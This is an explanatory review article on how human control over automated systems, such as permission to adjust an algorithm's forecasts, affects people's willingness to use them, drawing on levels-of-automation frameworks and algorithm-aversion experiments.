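# Human control over automated systems and people's willingness to use them

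## What control and willingness mean, and how they are measured

Human control over an automated system is the power to direct, adjust, stop or overrule what the system does. Psychologists, engineers and economists have often found that people are more willing to use a system when they have some control over it than when they must accept its output unchanged. But researchers do not all define "control" or "willingness" in the same way, and some of the apparent disagreements between studies result from these different definitions.

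Suppose someone can cross town in any of three cars. She drives the first one herself, which gives her full human control. The second has no controls for her to use, so it has full autonomy. The third drives itself, but she can take over whenever she likes, and the car can brake for a cyclist she has missed or hand the driving back to her at roadworks. This is a mixed-initiative design, in which either the person or the machine can start an action or take over. If the car couldn't step in or hand back the driving, and only she could switch the driving between them, it would be a human-initiative design. A survey question about "a car you can take over" would fit either design.

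Even in a car without controls, the passenger chooses the destination. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), which uses driving as a model for autonomy in software, points out that people make this choice at every level of driving automation. "Full" autonomy is always relative to a particular task.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have used scales to describe degrees of automation since *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The scale from that report has ten levels. In the version people usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. Over the next few levels it offers options, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, one form of what engineers call a human in the loop. At level 6 it goes ahead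 unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

A level of automation therefore combines how much of a task the machine does with how much it may do without approval. Some steps between levels change who acts, but those from 7 to 9 change only when the machine reports to a human. At all three levels it acts alone, then reports always, on request, or when its program calls for it. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

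In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the single scale of automation into four. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and designers can set each of these functions anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A navigation app gathers and analyses traffic data without the driver's help and proposes a route, but does none of the steering, so any single level of automation assigned to it would be arbitrary.

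The engineering body SAE International publishes levels of automation for cars, arranged like a single ladder from 0 to 5. The step that matters most to a passenger, from Level 3 to Level 4, depends on who must deal with a failure rather than on driving skill, as *Defining AI-Native Systems* explains. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state with no human available, though only within the places, weather and types of road that people have specified for it.

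Any claim about "how much control" someone has involves at least four questions: who starts an action, who carries it out, who can stop it, and who has the final say. Some fields make finer distinctions. For software teams, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to start a task from the authority to divide it into parts, to carry it out, and to change the terms on which people and AI work together. A person may also be able to stop a system without being able to take over its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps for a user) by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time, while a "consultant" can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to do the work directly. Whether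 anyone can undo the result is a separate question, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats as a property of the action. A payment may be irreversible even though a person approved it, while a calendar entry that an agent made without approval is easy to delete.

How much these distinctions matter shows up when someone tries to put them back together. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores a system from 0 to 1 on three dimensions, with higher scores meaning more automation. Decision authority scores 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two scores rise as overriding the system gets harder and as people take longer to notice a failure. The overall score is the largest of the three:

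A = max(A_decision, A_override, A_detection)

Suppose a person approves every decision (0.5) and can override easily (0.2), but failures stay hidden for a long time (0.9). The formula takes the highest score, 0.9, and so rates the system as highly automated despite the approvals. The paper mentions the average and the product as alternatives, which here give about 0.53 and 0.09. Taking the maximum makes sense to a safety engineer, for whom one weakness is enough to let harm through. A prospective user may not weigh the scores that way, because they can see the approval button but not how slowly failures are detected.

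The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the ladder on other grounds. A single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman's framework, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises, puts the two on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. For example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while its owner chooses the moment, the framing and which pictures to keep. The distinction matters for research on willingness because a survey that compares a partly automated car with one that has no steering wheel changes both how much the car does and whether the passenger can intervene. If acceptance drops, researchers cannot tell from the survey which change people minded.

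### Perceived and actual control

Actual control is the influence a person really has over what a system does. Perceived control is the person's belief that they have such influence, and it can be wrong in both directions. A passenger behind a steering wheel may feel in charge although a sudden failure would leave her no time to steer. Another may feel helpless in a car that has an emergency stop, because nobody told him about it. People choose on what they believe at the time, so perceived control bears most directly on whether they get in. What happens on the road depends on actual control. (Whether people truly direct a system and can answer for it, the concern behind the phrase "meaningful human control", is a further question.)

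Surveys often use a third notion with a confusingly similar name, "perceived behavioural control". It comes from the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitudes, on social norms and on how easy or hard they expect the behaviour to be. According to Newcastle University's *Theory of planned behaviour*, the psychologist Icek Ajzen, who proposed the theory, at first treated the term as interchangeable with self-efficacy, a person's confidence of being able to do something. Ajzen's *Perceived behavioral control, self-efficacy, locus of control* (2002) later made it an umbrella term for two components, self-efficacy and controllability. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Measuring Constructs*, a guide to writing such surveys, controllability items ask whether performing the behaviour is up to the respondent. If the behaviour is riding in a driverless car,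 these items measure whether people feel free to get in or stay out, not whether they can control what the car does afterwards.

A recent survey makes the gap plain. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, showed 202 people videos of a car and told them that it was fully automated (SAE Level 5) and would do all the driving, hazards included. Respondents then rated three statements about perceived behavioural control: that they were capable of using such vehicles, that they would have no difficulty, and that it would be easy. Higher ratings went with stronger intentions to use the cars, with a standardised coefficient of 0.48. Read quickly, that is evidence that control makes people willing. Yet nobody in the scenario had any control over the driving, and Pan and colleagues state that their measure concerns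 capability and not keeping physical control of the vehicle. What they found is that people who expect to cope with a driverless car are more inclined to use one, which is believable and fairly unsurprising. (It is also a correlation from a single sitting, in a sample where 70% were aged 18 to 24 and 58% had driven for less than a year.)

Results under this label cannot simply be combined with results about steering wheels, vetoes and off switches. In their review of earlier work, Pan and colleagues place a study of perceived behavioural control and driverless buses beside one of "perceived control over Level 3 automated vehicles", in which a human driver still has a role. The only way to tell which kind of control respondents had in mind is to check the wording of each questionnaire.

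### What people say and what they do

Stated willingness is what people say they would use, and revealed willingness is what they use when the choice is real. Most surveys measure stated willingness with an intention scale. In Pan and colleagues' survey, for example, respondents rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I will try to use AVs". These scales dominate research on driverless cars because they are cheap to run and can cover machines that nobody can buy yet. However, respondents give up nothing by ticking 5, and they may be picturing a quite different car from the one that eventually arrives.

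Other stated measures record how much autonomy people would allow a system. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from software developers by the highest degree of AI autonomy each would accept for a task. In 74% of responses, the developer kept the decision or wanted no AI at all. In another 10%, the AI could proceed unless the developer chose to veto it, and 16% accepted full automation. These categories are more useful to a designer than an average intention score because they show which powers people want to keep. But the developers were only reporting what they would accept, without the pressure of a deadline or a colleague already using the tool.

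Stated measures can also contradict one another. *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment* (2025), a study of Chinese attitudes to driverless cars, notes that in many surveys acceptance fell as automation rose, whereas Bansal and colleagues found that people would pay more for full automation than for partial. Both findings could be true of the same public. A few wealthy enthusiasts can raise the average amount people would pay while most people's acceptance falls, and full automation, unlike partial automation, lets people do something else on the way.

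Records of behaviour show what people do, not just what they say, but they can be hard to interpret. Qasemzadeh (2026), in *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, logged what 160 people did in a mock exam registration system. Some configured everything by hand, some received a suggestion they could edit, and some received a finished configuration to accept, reject or reselect. People intervened fewer times in the two versions where the system did more. This could mean that they were content with its choices or, equally, that they had less to change, and Qasemzadeh warns against treating few interventions as good or bad in themselves. The logs also don't measure uptake, the share of people who choose to use a system when they are free not to, because the study assigned each participant a version at random. Figures for use at work may not measure uptake either, because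 an employer may have made the choice.

Willingness can also be measured by giving people a choice with money at stake, a method that falls between questionnaires and usage logs. An experimenter offers people two ways of doing a task, pays them for accuracy, and records which one they choose. The sums are small and the tasks artificial, but a wrong choice costs participants money, and the experimenter can change one feature of the offer at a time.

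### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the field one of its central terms. Its five studies had more than 2,300 participants in all. In the first, people played a university admissions officer and used real MBA students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The model outperformed people in every study, and in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as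 large as the model's. Still, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Those who had seen both forecasters were among the least likely to choose it, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a human's larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

Algorithm aversion, then, is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it err. Many later writers dropped the last part and cited the work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object to that reading, and their own results point the other way. In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the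 same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. The measure, called weight on advice, is how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 pounds to 152 after seeing advice of 163 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, or 45%. Participants moved that much on average when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from a human. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment about romantic attraction. The researchers expected participants to rely more on the human advice, but participants relied more on the algorithm's. But 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs than lay participants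 did, gave little weight to advice from any source. When given algorithmic advice, they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

Seeing the algorithm make errors is a likelier explanation for the difference between the two papers than control is. Control did differ, since a person who takes advice still makes the final decision, whereas participants in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) had to hand over all ten forecasts or none. But Logg and colleagues also ran the all-or-nothing choice, with the airline task from the earlier paper and no feedback on anyone's performance. Under those terms 88% preferred the algorithm to another participant, and 66% preferred it to themselves, so having to give up the final decision did not put most people off. The 2015 data also fit the explanation based on errors, since participants who had not yet seen the model perform either favoured it or were about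 evenly split. The drop from 88% to 66% suggests that people are also more reluctant to give up their own judgement than a stranger's. Participants in neither paper could use the model and correct it. When the 2015 team offered that option in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were readier to choose an imperfect model.

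## Forecasters who may adjust an algorithm

Most things worth forecasting are only partly predictable, so even the best model makes visible mistakes and is liable to provoke algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey guessed that people who expect errors might still accept a model if they could step in where they thought it had gone wrong. The researchers also knew from older studies that people who adjust a model's forecasts often make them worse, so a tight limit on adjustments was attractive. If a little adjustability (permission to change an algorithm's output) were enough for people to accept the model, their final forecasts would stay close to the model's.

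### The task and the choice

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school seniors had done on a standardised maths test. They gave each estimate as a percentile, the percentage of test takers the student had outscored. Participants saw nine pieces of information about each student. The statistical model, which analysts had built from the records of thousands of seniors, used only the same nine, so participants had no information about a student that the model lacked.

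Participants read that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average and might do better or worse with these 20 students. That error is large enough that a student the model puts at 60 could easily be at 42 or 78. The bonus was $5 for forecasts within 5 percentiles on average, and it fell by a dollar for each further 5, so anyone who missed by more than 25 got nothing. A participant who relied on the model would earn $2 at its usual error. People forecasting alone tend to do worse. In the paper's third study, those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, which would have earned them $1 under the laboratory's rule.

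Before making any forecasts, each person chose once whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Random assignment determined how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts. One group could not change them at all, a second could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace up to 10 of the 20 with their own.

Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could overrule half of the forecasts. A fourth group saw every model forecast and used it as they pleased, so they have no uptake figure. People in the other groups chose before seeing any of the model's forecasts for these students, so their preference for being able to intervene did not come from disagreeing with particular forecasts. A supplementary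 study with a different forecasting task gave the same pattern.

Participants who obtained the right to adjust the model's forecasts changed them less than they were allowed to. Those who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.71 on average. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who could override ten forecasts overrode 8.54 on average, and only 39% used all ten overrides. They made larger changes to fewer students' forecasts, and across all 20 forecasts they differed from the model by an average of 5.29 percentiles, about as much as the first group.

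### How small the permission can be

The second study tested whether a tighter limit on adjustments would make people less willing to use the model. It used the same task with 816 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and a top bonus of 50 cents. When people could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Tightening the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference.

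The payment rule makes this result more striking. With a limit of 10 percentiles, a participant who always knew whether the model was too high or too low could cut its average error from 17.5 to about 8 or 9, doubling her bonus from 20 to 40 cents. With a limit of 2, she could cut the error only to about 15.5, which still paid 20 cents. The smaller limit could not increase her bonus unless the model's average error for her particular students was close to a payment boundary. If people had been choosing the model for what they could gain by correcting it, far fewer should have accepted the limit of 2.

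From this, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people want some control over the outcome but do not particularly want more of it. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on not finding a difference, and the study could have missed a modest one. With about 208 people in each group, the published percentages give a rough 95% interval of −6 to +12 points for the drop from the 10-percentile limit to the 2-percentile limit, and of 12 to 30 points for the gain from no adjustment to 2 percentiles. So the first 2 percentiles of control probably matter more than the next 8, but the next 8 could matter too.

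The range of limits was also narrow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey point out that they tried nothing below 2 percentiles or above 10, and that uptake might fall at 1 or rise at 20. Each participant also saw only one limit, so someone told they could move forecasts by 2 had nothing to compare it with. Given a choice between 2 and 10, they might well prefer 10. The experiment shows that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly affects whether people accept a model when they see one offer, but it doesn't show whether they would be indifferent between two offers seen side by side. Staff can make that comparison when their company loosens or tightens its rules.

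How people used their limits suggests the same thing. They moved the forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles when allowed 10, 2.61 when allowed 5, and 1.33 when allowed 2, so each group used between half and two-thirds of its limit. The researchers found this surprising, since people with the smaller limits might have been expected to use nearly all of them. Participants may have been unsure how wrong the model was about a given student and taken the limit as a hint about how large a sensible correction would be. If so, they would have had little reason to care about the limit's size beforehand.

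### After people have seen the model's mistakes

Participants in both of those studies had to commit to a method in advance. Real users can abandon a model after seeing how it performs, and Dietvorst and colleagues had shown in 2015 that they are most likely to do so then. The third study, with 818 people, therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, participants could not choose their method. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them without limit. Everyone then rated the method they had used, learned how far off their forecasts had been and what they had earned, and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, their own judgement alone, or the model with adjustments.

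People who had been able to adjust forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method than people who had not. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who could move a forecast by only 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could move it freely. After seeing the errors, 53% of the people with limited adjustment chose it again in the second round, as did 51% of those with free adjustment.

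The third study also weakens an objection to the first two, that adjustable forecasts may have been popular because they were a compromise between two unattractive extremes. In those studies, people who couldn't adjust the model had to either tie their pay to a model they knew to be fallible or give it up completely. Those who picked the model still had to type in 20 forecasts of their own, which were not used. In the third study, everybody could choose the model alone, their own forecasts alone or a model they could adjust. Adjusting the model was still the most popular option in every group, with between 51% and 74% choosing it. That fits a taste for compromise as well as a taste for control, but it does show that people don't treat adjustment as just a second-best option.

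In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model alone, with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts unchanged. Those who had adjusted the forecasts also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. These results have attracted interest because they may mean that having some control over a model makes people trust it more and become more willing to give up that control.

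The paper raises a simpler explanation in a footnote. Participants in the group without adjustment made no forecasts in the first round. They watched the model miss ten times but never found out how badly they would have missed themselves, while the other participants had tried the task and found it hard. In the second round, about 70% of the group without adjustment chose to adjust the model and only a small minority went back to unaided judgement, so the 12% figure should not be read as rejection of the model.

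### Adjusting another person's forecasts

If letting people adjust forecasts works by reducing their dislike of machines, it should have less effect when the forecasts come from a person. A supplementary study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested this with about 2,000 people. Some could use an algorithm's forecasts, and others could use those of a previous participant who was not an expert. Both groups read that their source was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%. The odds of choosing the outside source rose by a factor of about 2.6 in both groups.

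People are reluctant to commit to fallible forecasts, whether from an algorithm or a person, and become less reluctant when they can make small corrections. Participants relied on the algorithm more readily than on a stranger, as in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Because the reluctance applies to both sources, letting people adjust forecasts can greatly increase their use of an algorithm but do little to make them prefer it to a person. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had people choose between an algorithm and an equally accurate person. Permission to adjust the forecasts raised the preference for the algorithm by only 7 percentage points, much as one would expect if it makes both options more attractive.

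### A replication with bicycles

All of these results came from one research team, and nearly all from one task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic comparison with a new task in a preregistered study. Their 280 participants, recruited online through Prolific, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. Rentals could range from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190, and participants read that the model's predictions were off by 80 rentals on average. The best forecasters could earn a £5 bonus.

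As in the original, people chose once, before making 20 predictions. Of those who had to take the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose the model (47 of 92). Of those who could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose it (65 of 88). The remaining 100 participants could use the model freely and so had no choice to make.

The gain is almost the same as in the original online studies.

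| Experiment | Permitted change | Uptake without adjustment | Uptake with adjustment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Study 1 (laboratory) | up to 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% | 44 |
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Study 2 (online) | up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles | 47% | 70% | 23 |
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, supplementary study, algorithm | up to 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% | 23 |
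| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, supplementary study, another person | up to 5 percentiles | 21% | 41% | 20 |
| Bohlen and colleagues (online) | up to 50 bikes | 51% | 74% | 23 |

The first study is the most often quoted, but its result is unusual. Its larger gain comes mainly from a lower starting point, since uptake with adjustment is about 70 to 75% in every experiment with an algorithm. It is unclear why so few of the laboratory participants accepted the unchangeable model. Higher stakes may not be the reason, because Bohlen and colleagues also offered a sizeable bonus and still found that half their participants would accept it. One guess is that the laboratory participants, whose average age was 22, had sat such tests a few years earlier and felt confident judging other students' results. As a single estimate of the gain, 23 points is probably better than 44.

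People's initial willingness to use an algorithm also depends on details unrelated to control. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2024) reports four experiments in which participants chose between forecasts made by people and by algorithms. Their choices changed when they got feedback on results and when the experimenters labelled the forecasts differently. Telling participants how accurate each kind of forecast was could cancel the effect of the feedback. Where most people would accept a model anyway, letting them adjust it can raise uptake less.

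Bohlen and colleagues did not test whether a little freedom to adjust forecasts works as well as more. Their only limit, 50 bikes, was large compared with an average of 190 and a typical error of 80. The evidence on that point still comes from the second study of 2018 and a supplementary study by the same team, which varied how many forecasts people could overrule and again found that the amount of freedom made little difference. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), who compared control over a model's output with control over how the model is built, only partly confirmed the earlier findings on the basic effect and warned about reproducibility.

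### Showing people how the model works

The bicycle study had a second purpose. Many computer scientists believe that people distrust models because they cannot see how the models reach their answers, and that the remedy is transparency. If that were right, a person who understood a model might no longer feel the need to correct it. Bohlen and colleagues built theirs so that its reasoning would be visible. It is a generalised additive model, which means that it adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information:

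predicted rentals = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + … + f₆(type of day)

Because the contributions don't interact, each one can go on its own graph. A reader can see, for instance, how the prediction changes with temperature when everything else stays the same. About half the participants saw these graphs before choosing, and the rest saw nothing about how the model worked.

Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues had expected transparency to help, perhaps most when people could not adjust anything. They conclude that giving users some control works better than showing them the logic.

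The data suggest that transparency has little effect, but they don't settle the question. Only 180 people made the choice, and the published counts give a rough 95% interval for the effect of −11 to +18 points, so transparency could still have a useful effect. Both percentages also combine people who could adjust the model with people who could not, so neither measures transparency alone. The treatment was also mild. Participants saw a set of general graphs once, before making any predictions, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. Explaining a specific forecast, such as why the model predicts few rentals on a given evening, might have more effect.

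Still, *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from three experiments and offers a reason. People who were allowed to adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more, felt they understood it better, and followed its recommendations more closely. Explanations had mixed effects. They helped people retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complicated, and whether they were useful depended on how well the person coped with complexity. For some people, they lowered both trust and compliance. Being allowed to change a number is easier to grasp than an explanation, and people can benefit from knowing they may change it even if they leave it alone.

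People follow a recommendation more closely when they are allowed to depart from it, which seems odd at first. The laboratory group that could use the model's forecasts freely in 2018 also stayed close to them, ending up 8.18 percentiles away on average, compared with 18.66 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Seeing a forecast before forming their own view pulls people towards it. An organisation that can show staff the model's forecast first may not need to ask them to commit to it, though it would have no guarantee about how far they will stray.

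### Wider evidence

Hiring and admissions are a harder test than bicycles, because the people who make these decisions have resisted formulas for decades. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2020), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, asked students to predict the first-year grades of five university applicants by several methods. In one, a statistical model's predictions were final. In the others, students could adjust the model's predictions, choose how to weight each piece of evidence, or rely on their own impressions. They felt much less autonomy with the fixed model than with the other methods, among which autonomy was about equal. They also intended to use the fixed model least. Students could adjust predictions without limit in the first study (150 students) and within a limit in the second (192 students).

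That pattern, a large increase from no control to some control and then little change, looks a lot like the insensitivity to limits in the 2018 experiments. Here the students did a different task and tried each method in turn, which removes the concern that participants had nothing to compare. But they only stated their intentions, and they had to imagine the fixed model rather than use it.

The 2025 meta-analysis *Interaction Context is Key* combines 89 estimates from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion, and finds an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The remedies varied widely and included telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, so neither figure is an estimate of the effect of adjustability, but both are useful for comparison. By a standard conversion,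 a rise in uptake from 47% to 70% is an effect of slightly more than 0.5 standard deviations, which is about twice the average and similar to the effect of changing the setting.

There is too little research on working forecasters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey wrote in 2018 that studies of professionals would be especially informative, but the experiments described here used students and online volunteers who could win a few dollars or pounds at most. Professionals might respond more strongly, since a fixed model threatens their standing as well as their bonus. They might also respond less, since the national security professionals studied by Logg, Minson and Moore made little use of advice even though they kept the final say.

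A hiring experiment suggests that extra control may add little when people already make the final decision. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) had 181 people rate three job applicants, see an AI system's recommendation, and rate them again. Everyone could ignore the recommendation. One group could also set the system's priorities beforehand, such as how much work experience should count, and another read that an experienced colleague had checked the recommendations. People given neither moved their ratings only 6% of the way towards the advice, compared with 30% for those who had set the priorities and 33% for those told of the colleague's check. Only the effect of the colleague's check remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

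The result for control is promising but unproven. The figures of 30% and 33% are practically the same, and ratings varied enormously within each group, so the results don't prove that checking works and control fails. The recommendations were also scripted, so the priorities that participants set did not change them, which participants learned only at the end. Zysk and colleagues suspect that this may have weakened the effect of control, but any influence the settings had on ratings came entirely from participants' belief that they worked.

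## Why having a say makes people more willing

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were about as willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though the smaller limit left almost no room for improvement. Either people want control for reasons other than better forecasts, or they overestimate what a small correction can do. Researchers have proposed four explanations that lead to different predictions.

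A shop manager who can change a computer's sales forecast may value that control because she expects to correct errors, for instance when the data leave out Saturday's street festival. If that is her reason, control should matter most to her when errors are common, easy to notice and easy to fix. She should care little about a control that is too weak to fix them or that she must use before seeing the forecast.

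She may instead value deciding for its own sake. She would then want the final say even if she agreed that the computer forecasts better than she does. She would accept somewhat worse results to keep the final say, and she wouldn't need to use it very often.

Another possible explanation is that people feel some ownership of a forecast they helped shape, which makes them more willing to rely on it and defend it. They could contribute at any stage, including choosing the data for the model, but being allowed to contribute should have little effect if they never do.

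Finally, a user may be uneasy about depending on a machine, and feeling in control may make them less so. If so, a slider that does nothing should reassure them as much as a real one, as long as they believe it works.

All four explanations could be true at once. People who are allowed to adjust a forecast get a chance to correct it, a decision to make, a share in the result and a feeling of control, so the basic experiments can't show which of these matters. To separate them, researchers have to offer one without the others.

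### Mistakes that are easy to fix

The most direct support for the error-correction explanation comes from a crowdsourced experiment with 750 participants, reported in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*. When an automatic tool gets something slightly wrong, the user must either run it again or fix the result by hand. The paper argues that this choice depends on how accurate the tool seems and on its "controllability", meaning how easily and how much a person can change the result. In a game-like task, participants who could easily correct the results were just as satisfied when the tool was very inaccurate as when it was accurate.

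Photo editing shows why this might happen. Suppose an app cuts a person out of a picture and leaves off an ear. The user sees the mistake at once and paints the ear back in with a brush. She may prefer this app to one that makes fewer mistakes but has no brush, because she can fix an error in a few seconds instead of having to discard the picture.

Forecasters can't tell that a forecast is 20 percentiles too high when they receive it, so they have to guess which way to adjust it. The 750-person study therefore applies better to tools whose errors people can see, such as image editors, than to the models in the adjustment experiments. The study also measured satisfaction rather than uptake, and people who can easily fix a result probably also feel in control of it.

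### A say over the result or over the model

People can influence an algorithm before or after it produces a result. Process control is a say over how the system is built, such as its inputs or training method. Outcome control is a say over the result in a particular case. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, include in it the right to appeal against a prediction as well as the right to change it. People who want to catch mistakes need outcome control, because they have to see the forecast first, but process control could be enough for those who want to feel that the forecast is partly theirs.

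*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a laboratory in Wolfsburg, Germany. In the experiment, 157 students forecast the price of an imaginary share in ten rounds. Four known factors and some random variation determined the price. Each forecast earned up to €1.20, depending on how close it was. The students chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a "forecasting computer", which made the best possible use of the known factors. They read that seven out of ten of the computer's past forecasts had earned at least half the maximum payment. As in the 2018 experiments, they made the choice once, before the first round.

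Of the students who had no influence over the computer, 44% chose it (23 of 52). Of those who could adjust each of its price forecasts by up to €5 (the price averaged €100), 69% chose it (36 of 52). The remaining students could not adjust the forecasts but could choose one of four settings for how heavily the computer weighted market sentiment, one of the four factors. Of these, 58% chose the computer (31 of 53).

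The gain from adjusting the forecasts, 25 points, is close to the 23 points found in the online experiments. The gain from choosing a setting was 14 points, which could be due to chance. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that a general opportunity to influence an algorithm isn't enough and that people want the last word on its results.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Only one of the two gains was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they differ, and Gubaydullina and colleagues report no direct comparison. In the published counts, adjustment was ahead of the setting by 11 points, with a rough 95% interval of −8 to +29. The setting was also the weaker tool. The instructions described sentiment as a medium influence on the price and the other three factors as strong ones, which Gubaydullina and colleagues acknowledge may have made the choice seem unimportant.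 By contrast, a student who always moved the forecast in the right direction by the full €5 could have earned up to €3 more over the ten rounds.

Students who could adjust the computer's forecasts moved them by €2.11 on average and earned €9.99 in total, including a €4 fee for turning up. Students who had used the computer without any influence earned €10.00. If the hope of correcting errors attracted people to the adjustable computer, that hope was mistaken, but it could still explain their choice because they only had to expect to do better.

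Cheng and Chouldechova tested two forms of process control separately, and their results are harder to explain by error correction. Letting participants choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the resulting model, but letting them change the model's input factors did not. If they had wanted to make the model more accurate, choosing the inputs should have appealed to them more, because most online volunteers have some idea which facts about a case are relevant and few know much about training algorithms.

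Perhaps choosing an algorithm feels like choosing one's own forecaster, while changing its inputs feels like a technical chore. That would fit explanations based on a sense of ownership or on enjoying making decisions. Choosing inputs might also draw people's attention to what a model leaves out, or make them worry about making it worse. Both studies found little effect from a say over inputs, but the German estimate was positive and very imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

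Cheng and Chouldechova also gave some people both outcome and process control. These people were no more willing to use the model than people with only one kind of control. If outcome control worked by letting people correct errors and process control worked by giving them ownership, the effects might be expected to add up. They did not, so both kinds of control may satisfy the same wish, and either may be enough to satisfy it. It is also possible that no more than about the usual 70 to 75% of people will choose a model, because the rest prefer their own judgement on any terms. The result fits both explanations, and the study only partly replicated the basic adjustment effect.

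Gubaydullina and colleagues point out that understanding a system might also give people a feeling of control. But the graphs Bohlen and colleagues showed their participants did not noticeably raise uptake.

### Giving up the final say for a better result

In the experiments so far, participants who turned down the algorithm did the whole task using their own judgement. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, instead made participants choose between an algorithm and a human expert, and varied the terms on which each would decide.

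Each participant read one of 16 descriptions of an algorithm and an expert. The descriptions covered every combination of final say or automatic execution, and high or low benefit, for each of the two. With the final say, the participant would receive a recommendation she could refuse. With automatic execution, the choice would take effect without her approval, and in the investment scenario the money would leave her bank account. Each description ended with a small table comparing the two options. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely the expert") to 7 ("definitely the algorithm").

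In the first experiment people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected profit of 3% or 21%. The second used the same profits but gave each person a real pound to invest. Anyone who had chosen an adviser that offered the final say then saw one button to buy and another to abort. In the third, people imagined that an algorithm or an expert would pick someone for them to date, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.)

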